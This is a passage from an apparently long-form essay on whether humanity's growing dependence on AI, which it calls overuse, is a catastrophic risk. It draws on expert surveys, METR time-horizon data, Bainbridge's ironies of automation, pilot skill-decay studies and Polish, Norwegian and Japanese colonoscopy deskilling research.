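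The experts' written comments suggest that many of them had more immediate problems in mind. One justified a high rating for overreliance by citing lawyers who had filed court papers containing material AI had made up. That is over-reliance on bad output, and it could happen to a lawyer who had lost no skill. Another came much closer to the WALL-E problem, describing an erosion of judgement that "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". A third chose loss of agency as a top concern partly because it would be "highly neglected", and feared that people would come to depend on millions of interacting AI agents they could not simply turn off.

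The experts on average gave each of the two dependence risks a chance of between 5 and 10 per cent of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took sensible, cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. These figures are hard to take at face value. Saeri and colleagues caution that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than most. The rankings are probably more informative than the percentages, though they too reflect what the scale could measure.

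The panel also disagreed about who is responsible for dependence, as one would expect when a harm results from many reasonable choices. One expert held users primarily responsible for the loss of their own agency. Another held the developers of general-purpose AI primarily responsible, because their designs determine how much autonomy people keep. A third blamed businesses that buy AI systems and have reasons to ignore safeguards against overreliance.

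### Only a contributing cause?

Someone could accept all these distinctions and still deny that overuse belongs beside misuse and loss of control. On this view, dependence matters only because it makes those two dangers more likely or more damaging. The army with the jammed AI loses because it has an enemy. People who have stopped checking an AI system's work suffer for it only when the system goes wrong. If we could prevent misuse and keep AI systems under control, depending on them would carry little danger, much like depending on plumbing.

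Critch and Krueger seem to support this view, since they list enfeeblement as a condition that leads to catastrophe and not as a catastrophe itself. But their report covers only human extinction, which they chose because it is concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. In such a report, a harm that leaves everyone alive can count only as a possible cause of extinction. In the same passage, they also call enfeeblement "a serious risk to the value of human society as it currently exists", which is a concern separate from extinction.

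Nor would it be a reason to neglect overuse if it were only a contributing cause. Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow a rough formula from engineers who study accidents:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

The multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. A society that cannot manage without AI is more vulnerable and less able to cope, so every hazard involving AI is more dangerous to it. Hendrycks and Mazeika also argue that asking how various factors contributed to a failure in a complex system is more useful than looking for the one "root cause". A safety engineer who found one weakness that worsened dozens of hazards would want to fix it early.

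The objection also doesn't cover some disasters. Suppose a solar storm knocks out the data centres of a country where AI runs the hospitals, water supply and power grid, and nobody remembers how to run them by hand. People would die because they depended on something that stopped, even though no one had attacked the country and no AI had pursued an aim of its own. Better policing or more obedient AI would not have saved them. Forster's Machine fails in roughly this way, through wear and neglect.

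Reducing misuse and loss of control could make overuse worse. People are wary of AI that deceives them or that criminals can hijack, which gives them a reason to keep using their own skills. Once AI is safe and dependable, they have less reason to be careful about what they delegate. If overuse were merely a side effect of the other two problems, it should shrink as they do, but it might grow instead.

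The objection is harder to answer if machines are perfectly secure and backups are reliable, because dependence would then have no hazard to make worse. Overuse would count as a third danger only if losing the ability to manage without machines is bad in itself, as Russell believes.

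## When reliance becomes dependence

Someone who asks a chatbot for a soufflé recipe relies on it, but could use a cookbook instead. A hospital that can no longer read scans without its AI system depends on that system. Russell's argument is about this kind of dependence across a civilisation, so it needs definitions that distinguish dependence from reliance.

Reliance means acting on what an AI system produces, regardless of how one feels about it. A driver who distrusts his navigation app but follows it anyway is relying on it. Over-reliance occurs only when the output is bad, as when the doctor followed a wrong diagnosis. Dependence means being unable to do without the system except with great difficulty, even if its output is good.

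Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. They treat over-reliance as a failure of judgement in a particular instance, and "overdependence" as a lasting pattern in which people substitute a system for their own judgement and learning. They note that either can arise without the other.

A system that is always right can produce dependence without over-reliance. If a hospital's AI never misread a scan, the radiologists would never have a wrong reading to accept, but they could still forget how to read scans themselves.

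Over-reliance without dependence is easy to produce in a laboratory. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people a reasoning test and let some of them consult an AI assistant. When the assistant's advice was faulty, people who could consult it scored worse than those who had no assistant, even though they could have taken the test without it.

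More accurate AI would reduce the harm in the second case and do nothing about the first.

Most research has measured over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, reports that the usual method is to count how often people follow wrong advice. But a person may agree with an AI system because she had already reached the same answer, so many newer studies record her first answer and see whether she changes it. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves from her first answer toward the AI's. If she guesses that a jar holds 400 sweets, sees an AI estimate of 600 and settles on 550, she has moved three-quarters of the way, which gives a weight of 0.75. These methods can't detect dependence because they don't involve taking the AI away.

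The usual definition of over-reliance, accepting an AI's wrong answers, doesn't fit AI companions because a friendly conversation has no wrong answers. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) therefore sets the threshold at use that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the user's autonomy. This threshold is closer to dependence, since a person can use a companion in all three ways even if everything it says is kind and sensible.

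### Switching the system off

The obvious way to measure dependence is to withdraw the system and record how far performance falls, how long it takes to recover, and whether anyone else can still do the task.

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose regular "AI-off" tests, in which people work without help, and a formula for the trend:

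Drift = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) / time between the tests

A team whose unaided score slips from 80 to 74 over two years has a drift of −3 points a year. The "dependency ratio" is the AI's score on its own divided by the score of people and AI together. These measures have so far been tried only in a computer simulation. The ratio can also mislead, as an invented example shows.

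Suppose two hospitals, Northside and Southside, each scan 100 patients with cancer every month. Both use the same AI system, which would find 90 of each hospital's 100 cancers on its own. With its help, the radiologists at each hospital find 95, so the dependency ratio at both is 90/95, or about 0.95. Then the supplier goes bankrupt and the system stops working.

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
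| Cancers found per 100, with AI | 95 | 95 |
| Cancers found per 100, just after withdrawal | 85 | 60 |
| Time to get back up to 90 without AI | 2 months | 20 months |
| Extra cancers missed in that time, compared with finding 90 a month | 5 | 300 |

Northside had its radiologists read one scan in five unaided, and Southside did not. If both recover at a steady pace, Northside falls an average of 2.5 cancers a month short of 90 for two months, missing 5 in total. Southside falls an average of 15 short for twenty months, missing 300. Southside misses sixty times as many because its shortfall starts six times as large and lasts ten times as long.

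Dependence can be severe for one hospital but slight for the country as a whole. Southside's patients may still be all right if Northside can spare radiologists to read their scans. If every hospital in the country had trained its staff as Southside did, none could help. Russell's claim is about humanity as a whole, which has no outside group to turn to.

A withdrawal test also distinguishes people who cannot do without AI from those who prefer not to. In February, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that more software developers were declining to join its study of AI and productivity because they did not wish to work without AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some. Those developers might have managed well without AI. Their reluctance is some evidence of overuse, which includes losing the will to manage without AI, but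 it isn't evidence that they had lost the ability.

Outages are a crude version of the test. When Anthropic's AI model Claude briefly went down in February 2026, NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* quoted a founder who joked about the productivity drop and then realised he had not typed a line of code in two months. Other users compared Claude to electricity. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* counts 314,996 user reports of trouble with Claude in the first quarter of 2026. People clearly notice when Claude is gone, but their reaction to an outage of a few hours is weak evidence of whether they depend on it, because most of them can wait. The diary study *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) is a better test because it follows office workers through a period without such tools, though a diary is a better record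 of how people feel than of how well they work.

### From spectacles to pencils

A very short-sighted person who loses her glasses cannot drive, and practice will not restore her sight. On the first two counts, she is severely dependent on her glasses. But any optician can replace them within days, and she still does the reading herself when she wears them, so her skills stay in use.

Without pocket calculators, most people would be slower at sums and make more mistakes, but they could work on paper and would improve within weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues grant that this loss is less worrying, because calculators are highly reliable, arithmetic is a narrow skill and errors usually cost little. They think large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are different because the models are less reliable and people use them for reasoning, writing and judgement, which they need for nearly everything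 else. The gap in reliability will shrink as the models improve, but people will still be using them for much broader skills than arithmetic.

Satellite navigation lies somewhere in between. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment on real roads in which drivers who followed spoken and on-screen directions did worse on tests of orientation and route recognition than drivers with paper maps. The guided drivers had learned less about that particular route, but this doesn't show whether years of guided driving make people permanently worse at finding their way. Freire and colleagues leave the equivalent question about AI open. If satellite navigation failed, drivers who rely on it would struggle at first, but most would probably cope after about a week.

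Electricity is the most extreme case. If the supply fails for long, water pumps stop, food spoils, and hospitals can run only until their generators are out of fuel. Nobody can do the same work by hand. People accept this dependence because electricity is worth far more to them than the risk, and because engineers know how to restart a grid. The fact that people cannot do without something therefore does not prove that adopting it was a mistake.

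Dependence on other people goes further still. In his 1958 essay "I, Pencil", the American free-market writer Leonard Read argued that nobody knows how to make a pencil. It takes loggers, graphite miners and factory hands, as well as the people who make the loggers' saws and grow their coffee. Each of them knows a small part, and prices coordinate their work. This complicates Forster's story, in which the Machine fails after the last people who understood all of it have died. Nobody ever understood the whole process of making a pencil, yet pencils get made because somebody understands each part.

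### "We have always depended"

These examples suggest an objection to Russell's whole argument. People have always depended on tools and on one another, and new tools have often caused the same alarm. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king, Thamus, who is offered writing and fears that it will make people forgetful. Thamus says they will trust marks on a page instead of their own memories and will seem wise without being so.

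Thamus was partly right that writing would weaken memory, since few people today could recite an epic poem by heart. But writing also gave people statute books, algebra and a way to respond to authors who had died. On this view, critics of a new tool can see which skill people will lose, but not yet which skills will replace it. Anyone who predicted ruin from writing, printing or the calculator would have been wrong, and it isn't obvious why AI should be different.

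The usual reply is that earlier tools all still required some people to understand the work. Someone had to know the law to apply the statute book, and someone had to understand arithmetic to design the calculator. This generalises Russell's point to Fridman that knowledge on paper can't run anything until a person learns it. A sufficiently general AI could replace the understanding of lawyers and engineers as well as that of their customers. On the withdrawal test, losing an earlier tool often caused a large fall in performance, and recovery was sometimes slow, but somebody could always still do the work.

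This reply weakens the argument from history, because a long run of tools that spared the specialists is weak evidence about one that might not spare them. The reply is also more than special pleading, although critics of earlier tools also had reasons to think their case was different. Socrates, for example, complained that written words only repeat themselves when questioned, a fault that AI doesn't have.

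But the reply rests on a possibility. Specialists keep their understanding when tools only help them, and a few specialists may be enough, as they are for many existing technologies. The case for treating AI as an exception is therefore only as strong as the evidence that it is taking over whole jobs from the people who understand them, which is also the prediction in Russell's first premise.

### How much people hand over

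ICTbusiness reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, but that figure includes people who only ask for a recipe. How much of a task users hand over is more informative about dependence.

Anthropic's June Economic Index report (2026) compares people using Claude in a chat window with people using Claude Code, where Claude works as an agent. Among conversations that produced a blog post or article, the median chat had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Since the tasks were similar, the difference was mainly in how much of the work people left to Claude.

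Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. These are regular users of one product, and roughly 30 per cent of them have computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 per cent of American workers. They were predicting what AI would be able to do, not how much of their work they would let it do.

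Other results in the report fit the premise less well. In conversations about the tasks of highly paid occupations, Claude produced more per turn, but users also took about one and a half times as many turns. At least in this setting, people who got more from the AI on valuable work also stayed more involved.

AI developers probably delegate more to AI than other firms do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that agents were handling increasingly complex research tasks, while people still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy a system. The agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, but Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) pointed out that this measures how long they ran, not what they achieved. According to later OpenAI figures in Udinmwen's *AI agents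 ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed without human help 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

The length of tasks AI can complete has grown quickly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as how long a human expert takes on tasks the model should complete half the time. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update found some abilities still growing exponentially. In May, METR had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. For the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues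 (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks but still found the models' abilities getting harder to measure. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), suggests that the growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

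An employer cannot assume that a model with an eight-hour horizon can do a day of anyone's work. METR explains that its tasks are mostly in software, come with clear instructions and suit someone new to the project, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with company data on real work. At an 80 per cent success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. Models also still do worse on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

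People are delegating a great deal to AI, and more each month, where they can easily check the result. They have delegated much less of the work of deciding what to do and judging whether it went well. This supports a modest version of the first premise, but it doesn't yet show specialists giving up their fields to AI. These findings from late 2026 may soon be out of date, because the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling every few months.

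### Reasons to keep some of the work

Even if AI became better than people at everything, the economic principle of comparative advantage offers a reason not to delegate everything to it. Suppose an AI system can prepare 20 tax returns or 10 lesson plans in an hour, and a teacher can prepare one of either. Using the AI for a lesson plan means giving up two tax returns, while using the teacher means giving up only one. If computing time is scarce, more work gets done when the teacher prepares the lesson plans, even though the AI is ten times as fast.

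The argument weakens as computing gets cheaper, because an extra hour of AI may eventually cost less than a meal for the teacher. It also gives more reason to expect that people will keep their jobs than that they will keep their skills. Under comparative advantage, the teacher should stop preparing tax returns, so the principle predicts delegation as well as limiting it. It does not ensure that the tasks people keep are the ones a society would need in an emergency.

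People may also prefer to deal with other people. When Anthropic asked respondents what AI would never be able to do, many, especially those with at least 15 years' experience, named building trust and managing others. A patient may well pay more for a human nurse. But this preference protects work that customers can see, and hardly any patient minds whether a person or a program balances the power grid that supplies the hospital.

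The law can also keep people in a job. Ibrahim and colleagues expect that even very capable systems will need human oversight for legal and social reasons. A rule might require a radiologist at Southside to sign every report. But unless it also required her to practise without the system, she could sign reports for ten years and still find only 60 of every 100 cancers on the day the system stopped.

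## Whether people lose skills they stop using

The fictional Southside radiologists found only 60 of every 100 cancers once their AI system stopped, but Russell's second premise implies that real professionals lose skills in much the same way. Most of what researchers know about deskilling comes from factories, cockpits and hospitals, and much of it predates modern AI.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied plant operators. She described designers who think human operators are unreliable and so automate everything they can. The operators are left with the tasks the designers could not automate, which often include handling faults and emergencies. They spend their shifts monitoring a machine and rarely have to intervene.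 When they do, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but they have less because they have not been practising.

Bainbridge described how this would look in a control room. An experienced operator changes a temperature with a few small adjustments, and the process moves smoothly to its new level. A novice overshoots, and the process swings back and forth around the target. After a long time spent only monitoring, the expert may perform like the novice and struggle to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the process or from his own clumsy corrections.

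Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing, and those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build one. Someone who must take over from a machine in seconds has no time for that. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice on the job.

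Her paper is mainly an argument, with no measurements of how much skill operators lost. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual control. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, which is weak evidence against Russell's expectation that they will give up their skills willingly.

### How skills fade

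Psychologists have measured forgetting by training people, letting them stop practising and testing them later. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. The average loss was almost zero immediately after training, but 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person after that long a break does worse than about 92 per cent of people fresh from training.

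Arthur and colleagues found that people kept their skill at physical tasks and tasks done for speed better than their skill at mental tasks and tasks that call for accuracy. Riding a bicycle is the familiar example of a skill that lasts, whereas people quickly forget the steps of a procedure they rarely use. This finding refines Bainbridge's account, which treats the decay of manual and mental skills as equally serious.

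Medical skills fade at different rates. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, found that skill at defibrillation and at managing an emergency airway drops four to six months after training. Keyhole surgery skills drop after six to eight months, and skill at inserting a catheter for kidney dialysis lasts more than a year. *Surgery and technical skill decay*, a review of research on surgeons, found no single timetable. The shortest reported interval was 11 weeks, for medical students doing fairly difficult keyhole tasks. The loss is usually partial. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners still had about 76 per cent of the speed they had gained in training and 68 per cent of the reduction in errors.

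These studies mostly tested students and recent graduates, often after a short course. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* reviewed 37 studies, 30 of which measured retention to judge a teaching method, and found little evidence about senior doctors. Russell's premise also covers people who have practised for decades, who would probably lose their skills more slowly than the timetables above suggest.

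One reason is overlearning, which means practising beyond bare competence, as a pianist does when she keeps rehearsing a piece she can already play without mistakes. *Perfecting practice*, a plan for a trial of emergency airway training, lists the degree of overlearning among the factors that affect how long people keep a skill. Bainbridge recommended overlearned responses for emergencies because an operator can carry them out quickly, which leaves more time to think. But she added that they require frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and they only help with failures that somebody has foreseen.

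People who have lost a skill can usually regain it faster than they first acquired it. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured this in the 1880s by memorising lists of nonsense syllables, waiting, and timing how long he took to learn them again. He expressed the result as savings:

Savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn

If a nurse took 20 hours to master a procedure and needs 8 hours to relearn it five years later, her savings are 12 of the original 20 hours, or 60 per cent. The usual explanation is that a memory can be too weak for her to recall the steps unaided but still strong enough to help her when she sees them again. She also remembers what it is like to do the procedure well, so she notices her mistakes sooner. A test of what she can do on the day the machine stops working will therefore make her loss look more permanent than it is. Someone who never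 learned the procedure would not have these savings.

### Pilots without their automation

Airline pilots are a good test of Bainbridge's argument because they are highly trained and have worked with automation for decades. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

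Today's pilots fly regularly, but computers do much of the work. To find out how this affects them, Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator at NASA (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation, graded the flying, and asked the pilots roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight.

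The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. During the descent towards the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on 4 of 48 occasions with the autopilot on, and on 7 of 48 when flying entirely by hand. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised without any automation. They had more trouble with partial automation than with none. When they broke off an approach with the automatic throttle still running, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets, compared with 2 of 32 when flying entirely by hand.

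The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying. Casner and colleagues took away the flight computer and asked them to navigate by radio beacons, which all had once learned to do but none still practised. All but one could tune the equipment, but four failed to set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum safe height, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the approach. Only one pilot finished without a significant error.

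The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. When the altimeter began to lag, every pilot said that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings became false, 15 of the 16 pilots slowed until the stall warning went off (in a stall, the wings no longer produce enough lift). Half the pilots set it off no more than twice, and the others between 4 and 13 times.

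Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors. Stephen Casner and colleagues suspect that the pilots who kept their skills were those who kept following the flight in their heads while the computer flew it. Casner told Inside Science that more capable automation makes the problem worse because "the pilot is pushed farther and farther away from it".

The study has no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, and nobody had tested these 16 pilots earlier in their careers. It therefore can't show how much the automation was responsible for some skills being in worse condition than others, a pattern that fits the older research on forgetting. The pilots also had to manage without the advice a real co-pilot would give. Hand-flying may be less durable than the results suggest. In a later simulator study of 126 airline pilots, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen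 Hoermann found that those with less recent practice flew less precisely by hand.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In its final report of July 2012, the French accident investigation bureau (BEA) reached a more complicated conclusion than the common claim that the crash proves automation has made pilots forget how to fly.

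Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because the readings disagreed. The aircraft could still fly, but the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The crew never recognised the stall, although the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute, and the aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

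The BEA blamed the crew's control inputs, their failure to diagnose what was happening, and the design of the cockpit systems. No display clearly showed the pilots that the airspeeds disagreed, and the flight director, which shows a pilot which way to steer, may have encouraged the co-pilot to keep pulling up. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low and came back when he lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to trigger the warning.

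The BEA found that the co-pilots had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. It did not conclude that years of using the autopilot had worn away the pilots' skills, and the co-pilots could not have lost skills they were never taught. Other crews had met the same icing fault and flown on safely.

The accident still supports Bainbridge's argument. The automation handled the routine hours over the ocean, then returned control to the crew at night, in a storm area, with false instrument readings. The BEA criticised the assumption that a surprised crew can control the aircraft at once and quickly find the right procedure. Its recommendations included more practice in manual flying.

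### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence about AI itself comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of how well an endoscopist finds adenomas is her adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one.

Late in 2021, four Polish centres installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They were part of a trial in which the date determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective study of the unassisted examinations from about three months before the AI arrived and three months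 after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

Before they began using the AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, when working without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), a fall of about a fifth. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, although the true fall could plausibly be anywhere between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

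But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in ways the records don't show. Busier doctors may also have hurried, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

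The results on AI days make this harder to dismiss. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is higher than the 22.4 per cent without it but lower than their rate before they had any AI. Deskilling may have cancelled out the AI's help, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case some of the fall on non-AI days had nothing to do with skill.

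Part of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Detection rates fell the most at the two centres where they started highest. The five female endoscopists' rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 men's went from 25.2 to 22.4, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Margaret Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, raised several of these concerns in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology. Zhou also noted that the study's overall detection rate was low. American endoscopists now have a target of 35 per cent, so the result may not apply to them.

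Even if the AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. These doctors had decades of practice and were still doing hundreds of examinations without AI. Nothing in the research on forgetting suggests that such people would lose a fifth of their ability in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was marking the screen. A doctor in the habit of waiting for a marker still has her skill but isn't fully using it, and she might recover quickly once she knew no marker was coming.

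van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, offered a more cheerful interpretation. They called the change "skill reallocation", in which doctors who no longer need to scan every frame put their attention into exposing more of the bowel wall or judging which growths matter. This is possible, but nobody measured whether the Polish doctors had improved at anything else. Replying to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for proper trials.

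### Later results from Norway and Japan

A trial published in June 2026 did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted examinations that found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

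| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (on days between AI days) |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after AI was gone) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after AI was gone) |

Neither Norwegian group of doctors was significantly worse at finding polyps after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Three of the six experienced doctors found fewer polyps than at the start, and three found more. The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but when the results were adjusted for differences between patients, they showed no clear benefit after it was removed.

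Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were switching between AI and unassisted days, while the Norwegians had stopped using AI altogether. If the Polish effect is real, it may therefore be temporary, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. The studies also used different measures, so a doctor who had begun to overlook tiny growths would do worse on the Polish measure but not on the Norwegian one. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

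*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, compared 4,712 patients at a hospital in Yokohama, Japan, that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. From 2021 to 2023, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, but doctors may have improved through ordinary experience over those three years, which could have hidden some deskilling. A February 2026 letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, used the same data to show that doctors working without AI had found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate of those working with it. The letter suggests that AI markers draw attention to trivial growths, which would be a harm from using AI rather than a loss of skill without it.

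*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review published in October, concluded that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or weakly designed studies and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems right for colonoscopy. The Polish result justifies running better trials but is a poor basis for predicting how AI will affect medicine.

### Accountants, programmers and worried nurses

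A clearer case of lost skill involves software that was not AI. In 2018, information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila published a study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than ten years. Lenharo (2026) reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that when the accountants lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This case is closer than the Polish study to what Russell has in mind, because the system had done the work for years and the knowledge was gone. However, the study covered a single group, and the skills were mostly mental and procedural, the kinds that fade fastest.

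Lenharo also describes an experiment at Anthropic in which software engineers learned less from a coding task when they had an AI assistant, though this is evidence about acquiring skills rather than losing them.

In a June 2026 survey of American health-care workers, 70 per cent of nurses and 77 per cent of physicians said they were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Eric Poon, who is in charge of health information at Duke Health, as telling a conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". Neither the survey nor the remark measures what anyone can still do. People may feel uncomfortable without a tool and still perform well. The reverse can happen too, since the 747 pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instruments handled the failures no better than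 the rest. But the worry does suggest that doctors and nurses would support efforts to keep their skills.

### Skills nobody needs any more

Losing a skill matters only if somebody will need it. Few people can now shoe a horse or use a slide rule, and hardly anyone is worse off. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and an executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, made this argument at the same conference as Poon. He used to worry that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, the technology had improved so much that "they don't need to open the belly".

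The colonoscopy figures can support him, even if AI caused the entire fall in detection in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Over 1,000 examinations, doctors using AI would find adenomas in about 80 more patients. If the AI is unavailable for 10 of those examinations, and the doctors' detection rate without it has fallen by 6 points, they would find adenomas in 0.6 fewer patients on average. A hospital would be foolish to give up the AI to avoid that loss.

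This calculation assumes that the AI adds 8 points to what doctors could do before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials exaggerate the benefit, because using AI on other days may also have made the doctors in the comparison groups worse. If so, the lost skill harms patients every day, not only during an outage.

An outage is also the easiest case to plan for. A clinic can postpone colonoscopies until its system is working again, but a crew whose automation fails in flight still has to land the aircraft. The harm from a lost skill therefore depends on how urgent the work is, how often systems fail, and how many fail at once.

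People also need the skill when they have to check the machine. Bainbridge thought this put the operator in an impossible position, since managers install an automatic system because it does the job better than he does, then ask him to judge whether it is working. Someone who can no longer do the task is in an even worse position. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov pointed out that current colonoscopy systems do not warn a doctor when she has failed to expose part of the bowel wall or has withdrawn the camera too fast. She has to notice these mistakes herself, because she can make them without any markers appearing on the screen.

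The third need arises when conditions change. Sánchez describes a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. Given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who would not, it gave the higher risk score to the right patient only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Doctors who could still recognise sepsis had some protection against a tool like that. Nobody can rehearse for a new disease or an unknown fault, so Bainbridge recommended training people in general problem-solving strategies, which is also the kind of skill that fades when a machine solves the problems.

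Chehade's surgeons eventually stopped needing their old skill because better technology took over the rare cases as well as the routine ones. Bainbridge was writing about machines that left the rare cases to people, whereas a sufficiently capable AI might handle them, and might also check other AI systems better than any doctor could. But Chehade's surgeons had to wait 15 or 20 years for the better technology, and in the meantime patients with serious complications still needed someone who could open an abdomen.

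## Whether people fail to learn what AI does for them

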